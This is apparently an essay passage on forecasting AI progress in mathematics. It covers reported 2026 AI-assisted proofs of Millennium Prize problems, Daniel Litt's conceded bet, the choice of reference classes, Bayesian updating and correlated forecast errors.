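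OpenAI had started only a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the problems. It tried its model on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Brown and his colleagues knew far more about the model than the LEAP panel could have known a year before, and they still didn't expect a solution.

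The second proof was of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 a research version of Claude improved a partial result on a closely related question, raising a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Alpöge says the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that the millions of lines of Lean code he released verify it, according to Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Anthropic's August statement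 may still have been right, since it was only about the techniques Claude had used then.

If Clay has to recognise a proof before it counts, neither proof can count by the end of 2027. The median expert's 10% forecast will then have a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent, and Mayland's 2% will have an even better 0.0004. If a qualifying outlet publishes either proof by the end of 2028, the 2030 question will probably resolve as yes. The median expert's 20% will then score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. The same two proofs will have made these forecasters look good on one deadline and poor on the other.

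Other forecasts of nearly the same event may resolve differently. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. By June 2026, its 17 forecasters' median date was December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. That easily satisfies "substantially assist", but someone could argue that the AI wasn't "operating independently".

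### Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had been a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI and mathematics. In March 2025 he bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt would pay $750 if he lost and get $250 if he won. He would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought its chance was lower.

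In Epoch AI's podcast *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, released in January 2026, Litt explained what he thought was missing. He thought the open problems that AI had solved were about as hard as the easier olympiad problems, and he said no model could do a task that takes a person six months. Once models could do software projects of that length, he wouldn't be surprised if they also began doing high-quality mathematical research.

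A month later he expected to lose the bet. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged even what existing models could do, though this had affected the mood of his comments more than their content. He conceded in early August, after OpenAI published new results on ten open problems. No AI paper had yet met the bet's terms, and it had more than three years left to run, but he thought one would very soon.

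He told Be Giant that he had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way. The models already knew far more than any mathematician, and a person with that knowledge would have been doing excellent work, so he concluded that the models lacked some essential abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected. Others turned out not to be essential, because the models could make up for them with abilities that people don't have.

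The sign Litt had been waiting for, AI completing six-month software projects, still hasn't appeared. When Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, METR's latest measurements showed AI completing software tasks that take people about a working week. Litt had reasonably assumed that AI would become capable of long projects in mathematics and software at the same time. Hofstadter had made the same kind of assumption about chess and poetry.

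### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Mayland rejected "one in 25 years" because most of the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and the youngest problem he mentioned, P versus NP, dates from 1971. He put the average age at about 100 years. Seven problems open for that long add up to roughly 700 years, with one solution. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six problems left in 2025 is solved by the end of 2030 is about 4%.

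That figure is too low, because Clay chose these problems in 2000 on the basis that nobody had solved them. A problem of similar difficulty that someone solved in 1950 couldn't have been on the list, so counting the years before 2000 adds a century in which no listed problem could have been solved. The 25 years since then are a fairer sample, but they contain only one success, so the estimated rate is very uncertain. A 95% interval runs from about one solution in 1,000 years to one in four and a half years. The chance by 2030 could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 69%.

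Some panellists preferred a different reference class, AI's record on mathematical tests. AI had just reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, years earlier than most forecasters expected. A mathematician on the panel objected that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. This was correct, but less useful as a guide to timing, since the Navier–Stokes proof came only 14 months after the olympiad result.

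A third option was to ask how often people who run AI laboratories are right about their own projects. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement more weight than anything else and was surprised that others hadn't. One expert on the panel instead cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The solution came from a rival company 20 months after Hassabis spoke, about two months later than he had suggested. As far as outsiders know, his own team had not solved the problem.

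A past rate depends on the conditions that produced it. One solution in 25 years came from a limited number of mathematicians working at human speed. In the Navier–Stokes effort, 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 hours, about 100 years of continuous work. The true total was lower because the effort began with roughly 100 agents, according to The Pioneer. Once a company can buy that much work in a week, the old rate per calendar year is a poorer guide to future years, provided the work is good enough.

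But people can nearly always find a reason why this time will be different, as Hinton did for radiologists. A forecaster can guard against this by asking what would change first if the old rate were about to stop holding. One would expect AI to solve less famous problems in mathematics before the most famous ones, and it did, first easy ones and then the ten that made Litt concede. If software had been about to replace radiologists, hospitals would have begun hiring fewer of them, and they didn't. The check gave little warning in mathematics, though, since someone who waited for OpenAI's ten results had five weeks to change a forecast before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

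The evidence against the old rate is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. At one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more between the LEAP survey and late November 2026 would have been about one in 900. Two solutions in ten weeks is a rate of ten a year, but only four problems remain, and they may be the ones least suited to AI.

### How far one result should move a belief

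Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. A certain result has a 50% chance of appearing this year if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. If it appears, the new belief in fast progress is:

P(fast | result) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

A surprising result is evidence for fast progress only to the extent that it was more likely with fast progress than without it. Here it was ten times as likely (50% against 5%), so the odds on fast progress rise from 1:4 to 10:4. If the result had a 5% chance either way, it would be more surprising but should leave the belief in fast progress at 20%.

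If the result does not appear, that is also evidence, though weaker, and the probability assigned to fast progress should fall from 20% to about 12%. People who keep a mental list of AI's successes tend to skip this step, because a year in which nothing happened is easy to forget.

The test may also have been easier than it looked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it was, and that an easy test would give the result a 50% chance even under slow progress. The chance of the result under slow progress then rises from 5% to 18.5%, and the forecaster's belief in fast progress should rise to about 40%, not 71%. The same doubt applied to Hinton's joke test. It is harder to argue that the Riemann hypothesis was easy after more than 160 years of failed attempts, though the problem may have suited machines better than people.

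### Revisions that keep going the same way

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that whenever a strong new model comes out, people who weren't worried about AI become worried. If they had expected a model that good, they should have been worried already. Carlsmith was writing about the chance of catastrophe, but his argument applies to forecasts of any kind.

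A rational person can sometimes predict which way their next revision will probably go, though some people overstate the rule and deny this. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but a 1% chance that their confidence will collapse balances this. In the example above, the belief in fast progress has a 14% chance of rising by 51 points and an 86% chance of falling by about 8, so the average change is zero.

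This limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A person should never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. An expert who gave 20% for 2030 but thought one more impressive model would probably raise that to 50% should have started with a higher number.

Carlsmith noticed that he had broken the rule. He had put a 5% chance on an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance on sufficiently advanced AI being built by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. But when he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he knew he would be more frightened than an 8% chance implied. He attributes the mistake to treating the future as an abstraction, which left him shocked to see something he had already predicted.

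The Hypermind forecasters made a similar mistake with MMLU in 2022. After their first forecast proved far too low, their next one was still below the score that Steinhardt expected from combining two published models. They could have predicted that they would have to raise it.

Still, a rational forecaster can revise in the same direction many times in a row. If a milestone requires five earlier steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of reaching it starts at 33%. In about one case out of three, every step succeeds and the forecast rises five times, to 41%, 51%, 64%, 80% and finally 100%. In the other cases, a step fails and the forecast drops to zero.

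A series of honest updates can also move a forecast away from the truth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave the example of a danger with a 1% chance of striking each year until 2050. Each safe year lowers the remaining risk, so the forecaster becomes steadily less worried, even if the disaster comes in the last year. Someone who expected one Millennium Prize Problem to be solved every 25 years on average would likewise lower their forecast of a solution by 2040 each year until one appeared, and would always put the median date about 17 years away. Forecasts that stay a fixed number of years away, as in Grace's surveys, therefore don't prove carelessness on their own, though it is odd to assume a constant rate for a technology that is improving.

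A forecast that climbs to certainty may have been sound or mistaken, depending on how likely the climb was at the start. Forecasts that start at 33% should reach certainty a third of the time, but those that start at 2% should do so only once in 50 cases. One climb from 2% proves little, but if a forecaster makes many of them on unrelated questions, the starting numbers were too low.

Asked how his Millennium forecast might go wrong, Mayland guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. That fits his 80% forecast for 2040, since an 80% forecast should usually end up rising. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, which fits his guess only if he thought downward revisions would be less likely but larger. Otherwise, he had a reason to raise that forecast and didn't act on it.

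### Four misses with one cause

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the mathematical olympiad. The chance of all four happening can't exceed 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one, but it could be that high if one cause, such as unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, drove them all. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, which would make the superforecasters' view of AI look absurd, but this calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

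The truth is probably in between. Suppose the superforecasters had given rapid progress a 10% chance and thought that, if it happened, the four results would have chances of 70%, 50%, 80% and 20%. With suitably low chances if progress was not rapid, these numbers fit all four of their stated probabilities. The chance of getting all four results is then about 0.6%, or one in 180. The forecasts still missed badly, but the four results together were nearly 200 times as likely as simple multiplication suggests.

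Assuming the questions are independent also changes how much credit the AI experts deserve for being closer. Under that assumption, their four probabilities multiply to 0.2%, about 65 times the superforecasters' figure. If a single cause drove all four outcomes, the joint probability could be at most 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a difference of less than fourfold. Someone who mistakenly treated the questions as independent could go from mildly preferring the experts' next forecasts to being nearly certain they were better.

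The two Millennium proofs aren't independent either. The same generation of models produced both within ten weeks. OpenAI began its effort because of a rumour that it later traced to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, on a related problem about fluids. Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In the earlier example, one result raises a 20% belief in fast progress to 71%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 96%. If the second result was bound to follow from the first, the belief should stay at 71%.
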